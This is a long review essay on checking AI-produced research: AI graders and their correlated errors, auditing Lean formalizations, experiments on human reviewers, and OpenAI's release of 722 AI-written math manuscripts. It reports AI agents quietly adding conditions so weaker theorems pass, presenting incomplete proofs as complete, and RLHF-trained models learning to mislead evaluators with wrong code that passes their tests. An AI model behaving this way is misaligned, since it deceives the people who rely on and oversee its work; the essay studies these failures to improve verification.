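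### AI models as graders

AI graders do well when they can compare an answer with a correct one. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave AI models proofs to grade in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, along with a correct proof and a marking scheme. On a sample of 200, two of three cheap models agreed with human graders about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, for between a hundredth and a quarter of the cost.

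Grayzel then combined the three cheap models' verdicts on 1,000 proofs. When at least two models had to accept a proof, 91.2% of the correct proofs were accepted. When all three had to accept it, 85.5% of the accepted proofs were correct, the highest share of any rule. Users can therefore choose whether to miss fewer correct proofs or accept fewer incorrect ones.

The 85.5% would not hold for a harder set of problems. If half of the 1,000 proofs were correct, the judges were about 5.9 times as likely to accept a correct proof as a wrong one (0.855/0.145). If only 10% of an agent's proofs were correct and that ratio stayed the same, about 40% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

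An AI grader was even more reliable in law. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares how an AI model and two of the paper's authors marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. The AI grader wrongly accepted only 0.9% of all the answers, or about 3% of the wrong ones, since 28% of the answers were wrong. Most of its mistakes were rejections of right answers. It rejected 15% of these, some for lack of detail.

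There are good results for advanced mathematics as well. *GTBench* (2026) reports that an AI judge passed 82% of GPT-5's graduate-level proofs in graph theory, the study of networks, and that human experts passed 81%. Across all the models tested, the judge's agreement with individual experts was also close to the agreement between two of the experts. This second comparison matters because similar totals can hide many disagreements. Out of 100 proofs, a judge could pass 82 by rejecting 9 of the 81 correct ones and accepting 10 wrong ones. On one topic, however, the experts thought that the models had invented something, while the judge classed the problem as a wrong method. The study suggests that the judge has trouble with subtle errors in definitions, like the invented definition of "properly proximal" in the First Proof test.

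Research differs from these tests because nobody has the correct answer yet, and the statement a researcher hopes to prove may be false. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test with university-level proofs, includes some false statements. On one algebra problem, the human graders gave zero to solutions that "proved" the false statement, but the AI judges rewarded them.

Another problem asked for a proof that two conditions on a network are equivalent, but one of the conditions does not imply the other. Some of the stronger models noticed this and gave a counterexample, and AI judges marked them down for not following the instructions. One judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, gave one of these answers 0.9 out of 1. It acknowledged that the model that wrote the answer understood the problem better than whoever had set it, but deducted 0.1 because the question seemed to expect a proof. A specialist would care far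 more about the counterexample than about the instructions.

Finding an error in a long research paper is harder still. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) presents a program that located known errors in mathematical papers better than an existing method. Another AI model scored the program's answers by comparing the location it named with that of the known error. If the known error is somewhere in Theorem 1, the program gets credit for naming Proposition 1.1 inside the theorem's proof, even if the mistake is actually in Proposition 1.2. The score therefore doesn't show how often the program correctly identified what was wrong.

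Kirgis and colleagues provide a little evidence about whole papers. Their agents received AI reviews much like the human graders' reviews but still submitted weak papers. An AI review can help an author who acts on it, even if it is not reliable enough to decide whether to accept the paper.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding more AI judges might compensate for an unreliable one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much this helps in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Among ten AI judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A correlation of 0 would mean that one judge's error gives no information about the other's, and 1 would mean that both are wrong on exactly the same items.

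A correlation of 0.21 may sound harmless, but its effect grows with the number of judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would give as much information as n correlated ones is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation. For n = 10 and r = 0.21, this is about 3.5, which matches the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. However many judges a researcher adds, the result never exceeds 1/r, or about 4.8.

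With the same correlation, the second check in the earlier example would accept about 52 of the 140 wrong results instead of 28, and 84% of the results that passed both checks would be right instead of 91%. Ignoring shared errors can also change a study's conclusions. In up to 28% of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found that one AI system looked significantly better than another only if they ignored the correlation.

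Choosing more accurate judges does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. If a question has three wrong options and the models choose among them at random, they will agree a third of the time. The study found more agreement between more accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. Two copies of Claude are therefore probably a weaker pair of reviewers than two models from different companies.

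Even quite different models can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with Jev, another kind of AI system, as graders that follow a marking scheme. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident mistakes, even when they spent more effort on each answer. The study doesn't establish why. All the judges may have read the scheme too literally or learned the same habits in training, or the human markers may have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the "errors" would be faults in the marking scheme.

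*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two judges' errors can be correlated even if the judges have nothing in common. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of items. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. Now suppose half the items are so easy that both judges always get them right, while on the hard half each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each judge is still right on 80% overall, but they now agree on 76%. The extra agreement comes from differences in difficulty between items and isn't evidence of a shared bias.

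This matters for a study of why models are alike, but much less for someone who relies on two judges. In the second case, both judges are wrong on 8% of items, twice as many as in the first. All of these items are in the hard half, where a researcher most needs help.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. Eigner and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written programs do not fail independently. Two of the kernels that check Lean proofs also shared the Collatz bug. A test and an AI reviewer are probably a better pair than two AI reviewers because they work in different ways, but they can still share an error if the same agent wrote the test.

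Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of examples with trustworthy answers, using it to find out which mistakes the judges share, and choosing a voting rule before applying the judges to new work. In a research field, an expert usually has to supply those answers.

### What no program can do

In mathematics, checking fidelity means judging whether a formal translation matches the text. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this for every text. In their example, an author picks an equation in whole numbers involving n and some unknowns, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

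The remark uses only school algebra, but it makes sense only if N exists. The equation 2x = n, with one unknown x, has a solution for n = 0 but not for n = 1, so N is 1 and r is 1/2. The equation x = n has a solution for every n, so there is no N and no r. A faithful translator should translate the text with the first equation and refuse the text with the second. Lean's acceptance doesn't show that a translation is faithful, because Lean can give the missing N its default value of 0 and then accept the second translation with r = 1.

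Distinguishing the two cases is in general harder than the Halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all programs. Suppose the translator had a magic box that could. The translator could write a program that searches for a solution when n = 0 and stops if it finds one, then use the box to check whether the program will stop. The translator could repeat this for n = 1, n = 2 and so on. If N exists, the translator will eventually reach it. If N doesn't exist, the translator will keep checking forever and never find out that it should refuse.

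Bastounis and colleagues show that no cleverer method avoids this problem. For equations with nine or more unknowns, no program can settle every case, even with the magic box. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there exists" give still harder problems, with no upper limit to the difficulty.

The theorem rules out a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a refusal and is never wrong. It does not rule out one that sometimes answers "undecided", or one that is right about almost every text mathematicians actually write, since few of those texts define a number by an endless search. A translator could also avoid the difficulty by writing "if N exists, then…", although this adds a condition the author left out.

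Human readers have no fixed series of steps that settles every case either. If they did, a programmer could turn those steps into a program, and by the theorem no such program exists. An expert's advantage is knowing what the author probably meant, or being able to ask.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect frequent errors on ordinary texts, but in practice they can be very common. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta used other AI models for most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean experts who then read parts of the result. Meta had reported translating 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one translation without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the book on algebraic geometry and reported that the project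 had succeeded only on material already in Lean's main library. These comments come from an online discussion and don't give an error rate for all 26 books, but they show that AI reviewers had passed many translations that a specialist could quickly reject.

### Automating part of the fidelity check

Eigner and colleagues designed a fidelity audit that an AI system can largely carry out, with a person making the decisions. Before any tool runs, the system copies out the claims word for word and freezes the list, so that an agent can't later replace a claim with an easier one. It then writes the input for each tool directly from the frozen claim, because translating one tool's code for the next would also copy any misreading.

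The auditor sees the frozen claims, the source and the finished artefacts, but not the reasoning of the agent that produced them. It looks for common traps, such as a `sorry` in a Lean proof or patients missing from a statistical sample. It also uses two methods that a researcher could apply to any agent's work.

One is back-translation, in which the auditor writes down in plain language what the artefact literally does and compares this with the claim. For the blood-pressure script, this would give "averages the pressure column over all rows", which leaves out "patients who completed the treatment". In Eigner and colleagues' trial run, MATLAB could not directly prove that 6 divides n³ − n, so the AI system wrote n as 6k + r and had MATLAB check the six possible remainders r. The back-translation showed that MATLAB had checked the six cases but had not checked that they cover every number.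 That step is easy, but it appeared only in a code comment.

A back-translation can itself be wrong, particularly if the same model wrote the artefact. The other method runs the check again after changing one condition, number or piece of data. If the claim depends on that item and the check still passes, the artefact doesn't use it. Here are two examples:

- Change the status of the patient with a reading of 132 from "completed" to "withdrew". A correct script would now print 124, the mean of the other three. The faulty script still prints 135, so it ignores the status.
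- Take the misleading Lean theorem that 7 divides n − n³, and replace 7 with 11. Lean can prove that too, so the choice of 7 made no difference. But if someone replaces 6 with 7 in the sound theorem that 6 divides n³ − n, the proof fails, since 2³ − 2 is 6.

The auditor then proposes one of five verdicts for each claim. Cases from earlier in the report would fit them as follows:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
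|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The auditor found no difference from the claim | A script that averages the four patients who completed the treatment |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The chatbot's Lean proof with the correct factors |
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | The script that averages all six patients |
| Undecided | Nobody has settled what the claim means, or whether the artefact matches it | The largest value of xe⁻ˣ is 0.37 |
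| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | A Lean proof of the right theorem that still contains `sorry` |

If more than one verdict applies, "statement changed" takes priority, because a reader would otherwise take the result as an answer to the original question.

The audit could save an expert a lot of time. Eigner and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on claims with two possible readings, conflicting tool results, or a back-translation that only partly matches. Claims that have been proved with several different kinds of tool, and whose back-translations match exactly, need less attention. But those proofs can still all rest on the same misreading, and the audit may repeat it, because in the current version the same model writes the artefacts, the back-translations and the audit.

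Changing one item at a time has a similar limit, because somebody has to know which items should matter. An auditor that doesn't know that a W in the status column marks a withdrawal has no reason to change the W.

Eigner and colleagues have not yet run the audit, but they propose testing it on claims whose correct verdict is already known. A laboratory could do this on a small scale by having a specialist plant realistic mistakes in old scripts whose results are known to be correct. The share of planted mistakes that the audit accepts would estimate b for that laboratory's work.

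## Can someone who does not know the field do the checking?

Someone who does not know the field can do some of the checking, but how much depends on which knowledge they lack. A mathematician who has never used Lean still knows what the theorem should be and only has to find out whether the code matches it. Someone who knows neither the mathematics nor Lean has little to compare the code with except the agent's account of it. Researchers who knew their subject but not the tool have checked agents' work successfully, though it took them days or weeks. In one large experiment, people who didn't know the subject did slightly worse than they would have by accepting every answer the AI gave.

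### Knowing the mathematics but not Lean

Paul Erdős offered $1,000 for the solution to a problem about Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no difference occurs twice. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a Sidon set because its differences are 1, 2 and 3, but {1, 2, 3} is not, because 2 − 1 = 3 − 2.

A perfect difference set has a stronger property. On a clock with v hours, the gaps between its members, counted in both directions, include every number from 1 to v − 1 exactly once. On a clock with 7 hours, {1, 2, 4} qualifies, since the gaps are 1, 2 and 3 in one direction and 6, 5 and 4 in the other. Erdős conjectured that adding numbers can turn any finite Sidon set into a perfect difference set for some v. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2025) shows that this is impossible for {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}.

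While writing the paper, they discovered that Marshall Hall had published another counterexample in 1947, about 30 years before Erdős first posed the problem. Nobody seemed to have noticed, so they wondered whether Hall's proof had a flaw. They wanted to use Lean to find out but didn't know Lean, so they had ChatGPT write the code. This took about a week of full-time work with overtime, spread over a month, and produced more than 6,000 lines of what they call spaghetti code.

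They could rely on the kernel to check most of those lines, but they carefully checked the statement themselves, because that required knowledge of the problem. Google DeepMind's public collection of conjectures in Lean already contained a version of this one, which accidentally allowed v to be 0. In Lean, a clock with 0 hours is the ordinary number line, so this version also covered infinite perfect difference sets. Every finite Sidon set extends to one of those, by a fairly simple construction. The collection's version was therefore true, although the conjecture Erdős posed is false. An agent could have proved the collection's version in Lean and wrongly announced that Erdős was right.

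Alexeev and Mixon required v to be nonzero. They also tested their definitions by having Lean prove simple facts, including that every perfect difference set is a Sidon set. This is a good precaution for people who can't judge the code, because a badly wrong definition will often make a simple fact false. But this fact is also true when v is 0, so proving it would not have exposed the mistake in the collection. To find that mistake, a reader had to know that Erdős meant finite sets and notice that the code also allowed infinite ones.

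*Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a post from the University of Washington's programming languages group (UW PLSE), describes a graduate student who had a similar experience in 2026. The student had written a paper about how computers round numbers, with eight theorems proved by hand. Rounding twice can give a different answer from rounding once. For example, 2.46 rounds to 2.5 and then to 3, but rounds directly to 2. The student had little experience with proof assistants beyond one course, so Claude Opus 4.7 translated the paper into Lean.

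The agent proved several theorems in less than an hour. Then the student noticed that it had added conditions to some of the others. Lean accepted these weaker theorems because their proofs were valid. When the student asked for the original theorems, the agent tried for a while, gave up, and eventually produced a counterexample to a smaller result it needed.

The counterexample was logically sound, but the student had to know about rounding to decide what to do with it. The paper used a rule called "rounding to odd", which chooses the neighbouring value with an odd last digit, but did not fully define it for some unusual cases. The agent had filled the gap with behaviour the student recognised as wrong. The student talked to a coauthor, completed the definition and excluded one number format.

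A second counterexample showed that the rule also behaves strangely for numbers with only one binary digit of precision. This is probably because every such number except 0 has 1 as its only digit, so being odd doesn't distinguish one neighbour from the other. This time the theorem did need another condition, though a weaker one than the agent had added.

The agent proved all eight theorems, some with small corrections, in nearly two working days and more than 5,000 lines of code. Anyone could have found the conditions it added by comparing those in the paper with those in the code. But someone without the student's knowledge could not have told whether the fault was in the theorem, the definition or the agent's reading of it.

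### Asking the agent about theorems nobody has read

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, relied on AI even more heavily in 2026. For about two months, he and a collaborator, Anson Berns, did what he calls "vibe research", directing the work by chatting with an AI system. They studied when one logical inductor can justifiably trust another. Logical inductors are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work, and Demski asked it to verify everything in Lean.

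Demski read the written proofs as he would read an ordinary paper, but he did not read the Lean proofs or even the statements of the Lean theorems. He asked the AI how the formal proofs had gone and whether they established what the text claimed. Several times this revealed a large gap between the claim and what Lean had verified, and he expects there are more such gaps.

Demski's experience shows that such questions are worth asking, but not how many gaps they miss, because nobody compared all the statements with the text. An admission that a theorem falls short is also more informative than an assurance that it matches the text. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which an AI system's explanations made people more likely to agree with it whether or not it was right. Demski could have relied less on such assurances by learning to read the statements, which took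 one mathematician about ten hours of classes.

He describes the results he had collected but not yet understood as a possible "intellectual debt", by analogy with technical debt, which is quick, untidy code that saves time now but takes more work later. He wanted to know whether the Lean theorems matched their written explanations, whether the explanations matched the ideas he had tried to convey, and whether those ideas were a reasonable model of reality. Lean can't check any of these things, and an AI system that tries to please its user can make an idea appear to work by adding assumptions.

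Demski also thinks it has become easier for researchers to fool themselves with mathematics. An impressive mathematical model used to be some evidence that its author had thought hard about the subject, but now an author can ask an AI system to build one.

To make sure he understood the results, Demski slowed down and began writing them out himself. He had spent a couple of weeks on this and expected a rough draft to take at least a couple more. He also listed known weaknesses of the model, such as that it does not account for self-fulfilling prophecies, and released the chats and notes so that others could examine them. He was not confident that the project had gone faster than it would have without AI. Someone new to the subject would probably have needed much longer, because they would have had to learn the theory first.

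### Experiments on people who judge AI output

These researchers chose their own methods and had no comparison group. In experiments, the organisers know the right answers, so they can measure how many errors people miss.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an early result in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge the output of two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people approve of. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a long text. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run tests.

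| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but their mistakes became more convincing. Suppose 30% of an agent's programs are correct and a reviewer accepts 95% of the correct ones. With the programming figures in the table, the share of accepted programs that are correct would fall from 58% to 46%.

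Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgements to train the programming model on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The evaluators mostly relied on simple tests too. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluator wrote. A researcher who lets an agent revise its code until a few easy tests pass may run into the same problem. When the team rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people much less often. The models are old and were small even for their time, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

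Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested 192 people on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were unlikely to know these subjects. Each person got four questions with two possible answers, guessed first, then questioned an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked, and answered again. Participants knew the model was usually right but not always. The experimenters chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

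The participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. The paper's figures imply that they ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, which means they accepted about 62% of its wrong answers. Choosing by coin toss would have meant accepting 50%, since each question had two options. They accepted about 82% of the model's right answers. Only about 80% of the answers they accepted were right, compared with 75% of all the model's answers.

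Some of the questioning did work. In 40 of the 72 successes, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave a different answer than it had before the experiment.

Half the participants also read arguments from the model for both possible answers before they began. They were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

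Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. They think participants may have answered for themselves when they happened to know the subject and otherwise deferred to the model. If so, the improvement came from what people already knew and not from skilful questioning. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right.

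Experts also miss many errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports that AI agents had written on questions in areas where each specialist had at least one first-author paper. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests, and the team had planted errors in four out of five of these. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Even if they misjudged every sound one, they missed at least about 24% of the planted errors.

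Specialists did much better with help. In later rounds, an AI agent that disagreed with the current verdict on a claim had to present its evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. Part of the gain may come from seeing the same claims repeatedly. The study had no group of novices, so it doesn't show whether people outside the field could have judged the disputes as well as the specialists did.

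People who notice an error may also fail to act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who rated videos of teaching also checked an AI system's ratings. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised when it was right.

None of these studies gave experts and novices the same outputs, so they can't show how much better experts are at checking. The planted errors may also have been harder to find than an agent's ordinary mistakes. The studies do show that a specialist's signature on a report is weak evidence that the report is correct if the specialist worked alone and under time pressure.

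AI-written critiques can help non-experts. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people who critiqued a small model's answers to math questions from China's university entrance exam were right 53% of the time, compared with 46% for the model. This is a modest gain over a weak model, and the researchers already knew the answers to the questions.

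### Does using AI weaken the ability to check it?

People learn to find errors partly by making them, and an agent can remove much of that practice. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

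The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and an earlier pilot with 20 people found a larger one. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions that asked people to find faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

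The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted nearly all of its members by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
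| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have already been more interested in learning, so the table can't show that asking questions caused the higher scores.

A larger experiment found the opposite overall effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. The students took a test without AI straight afterwards. Those who could use AI while learning and writing scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who could not, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, though this result is less certain (p = 0.068). More students in the AI group broke the rules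 on the first test, which may explain about a fifth of the initial gain, but none did so on the second test.

The average result of 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes collected was also positive. The two experiments' results may differ partly because the participants had different goals. The programmers received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. The students' pay depended on how well they did, and 61% of those who used AI used it only as a kind of tutor. The 9% who used it only to do the work for them submitted much better essays than students without AI, but a week later, writing on their own, they had no advantage. These students had again chosen for themselves how to use AI, and there were very few of them.

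These experiments measured what people learned about a new subject in about half an hour. They did not test whether experienced researchers who delegate work for years lose the ability to check it. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior lawyers' later unaided work but not junior lawyers'. If the same is true of research, laboratories should worry more about students who have never done an analysis by hand than about their supervisors.

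### What a non-expert can check

A careful person from outside the field can do several checks. Each can uncover a mistake, but someone who knows the field may have to decide what the mistake means for the research.

| Check | What it can uncover | What still takes knowledge of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code again on the original data | Numbers that the code does not produce | Whether the code uses the method in the paper |
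| Open every cited source | A theorem or fact that isn't there | Whether a real theorem applies to this case |
| Compare the conditions in the artefact with those in the claim | A condition that the agent added | Whether the condition matters |
| Ask for a concrete example | A case such as v = 0 that looks odd | Whether the claim should cover that case |
| Ask for a counterexample | A claim that fails | Whether to change the claim or a definition |
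| Ask for the rows behind a result | Two patients marked W | What W means, and whether they belong in the average |

Tracing sources is especially worthwhile because experts often neglect it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists tested AI systems that answer questions about research papers. All ten compared the answers with the papers, but only one set out to check whether the full citations were correct. The others found wrong citations by accident.

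The person should do these checks on the artefact itself where possible, because the agent's description of it may repeat the original mistake. For example, counting the rows behind the blood-pressure average would show that the average covers six patients instead of four.

Outsiders find it much harder to notice what is missing, such as an unstated rule of the field or a standard method that the agent should have compared with its own. They also have little chance of establishing that a result is new. Even Alexeev and Mixon, who had searched the literature before they began, missed the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture that Hall had given in a passing remark after a theorem. A well-known book of unsolved problems cites Hall's paper two sentences before it states the conjecture as open. AI models could not find the counterexample even when the two mathematicians told them it existed. The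 mathematicians eventually came across it by chance while reading about a different conjecture.

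## What happens when results are released or used unchecked?

Releasing a result before it is fully checked leaves the rest of the checking to readers. OpenAI did this on an unusual scale on 6 October 2026, publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. A day later it withdrew three of them because of a single wrong sign.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts form 372 "families" of related papers. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single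 agent.

The newsletter writer thezvi (2026) quotes part of the prompt in *New Math from OpenAI*: even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". A similar instruction may have led ChatGPT to present incomplete proofs as complete in the First Proof test in June.

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, and the rest depended on whatever checking the model and OpenAI's staff had done. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower figure, 127 of the 372 problems (34%), probably because it counts problems instead of results.

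Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. One of the three, *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

A wrong sign can do this much damage because many proofs need two quantities to cancel. In a much simpler case, a proof might show that a number is zero by writing it as c − c. If the minus should have been a plus, the number is 2c. An object that exists only when the number is zero may then not exist, so a later paper can't use it. Lean would not accept a proof that c + c is zero for every c. According to thezvi, all three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs.

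Reports differ on who found the error. OpenAI says an internal audit found it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, attributes the discovery to unnamed experts. Both could be true if experts took part in the audit. The only evidence for the audit is OpenAI's own statement, but its account is more likely because it also revised 14 other manuscripts at about the same time, which an organised review explains better than scattered complaints from readers.

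The 14 revisions included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer conditions and a fix for an outdated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). By 29 November the number of withdrawals was still three. Infobae also cites an article in The Conversation reporting that OpenAI corrected other manuscripts whose faults had invalidated their conclusions. Those manuscripts may be among the 14 that were revised.

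Together, the withdrawals and the 14 revisions affect 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. thezvi argues that OpenAI's checking must have been good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found far more by now if there were many. This is a reasonable argument for the famous results, which attract readers. For the others, its strength depends on how many manuscripts specialists have read. Suppose 60 of the remaining 719 contain a serious error, and specialists have carefully read one in 20. They would have found about three errors, the same number as if they had read every manuscript and only three were wrong.

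The second case is very unlikely. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the list of abstracts overwhelming, at about 40 pages. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long.

The First Proof project gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. In October, 30 specialists spent two days grading at most 50 answers, or at least 1.2 person-days per answer. At that rate, checking 719 manuscripts would take one person about 860 days, or more than three years of full-time work. The true figure is probably higher, because the First Proof problems all had short known proofs.

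### Who should do this work?

OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. It promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the results and to withdraw any manuscript it could not repair. In February, it had also acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in specialised mathematics is hard to establish without expert review.

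Many mathematicians objected that OpenAI had passed this review on to them without asking. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power instead of scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared the association's statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so bad that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him.

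Editors were already overloaded before October. *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (Currier, 2026) quotes a New York Times article from June that describes journals complaining about a flood of AI-generated proofs that seemed plausible but were wrong in ways even mathematicians struggle to see.

Others were delighted. Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that one of the results would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, noticed that the papers he read were better at citing other people's work. Andrew Sutherland, who later audited the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but expected some of those without Lean proofs to contain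 errors, possibly serious ones.

The enthusiasts and the critics mostly agree about the facts. If Sutherland is right, the release contains hundreds of correct new theorems, enough to justify a great deal of checking. But OpenAI gets the credit on the day of the announcement, while unpaid specialists must spend months or years finding out which theorems are correct. Alex Townsend of Cornell was not surprised that one error had spread to several manuscripts, and thought that OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first.

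On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded, but it did not release the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Keeping it private spares other mathematicians from studying a proof that may be wrong. But nobody outside the committee can help to check it, and the public has already heard the claim.

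### Correct results that are not new

A correct result can be mistaken for a new discovery. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that the company's GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected him within hours. According to Dir.bg's *Учените разобличиха фалшив "математически пробив" на GPT-5*, "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that were already published. OpenAI deleted the posts and admitted the mistake.

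Like the W in the blood-pressure table, the label "open" was easy for an outsider to misread, and the person who kept the records could explain it in a sentence. Tao still saw value in GPT-5's work, because finding and sorting scattered papers can save mathematicians a lot of time.

The same problem came up with the ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. The press release described problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. Even careful checks for novelty can miss existing work. The First Proof team tested its February questions on AI models to make sure that no answers were already available, but an online solution to Fields Medalist Martin Hairer's question soon turned up, Scientific American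 reported.

A literature search can't settle a dispute over unpublished work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work, but not how much of the idea came from the group. To find that out, someone would have to compare what the researchers gave Claude with what it produced afterwards.

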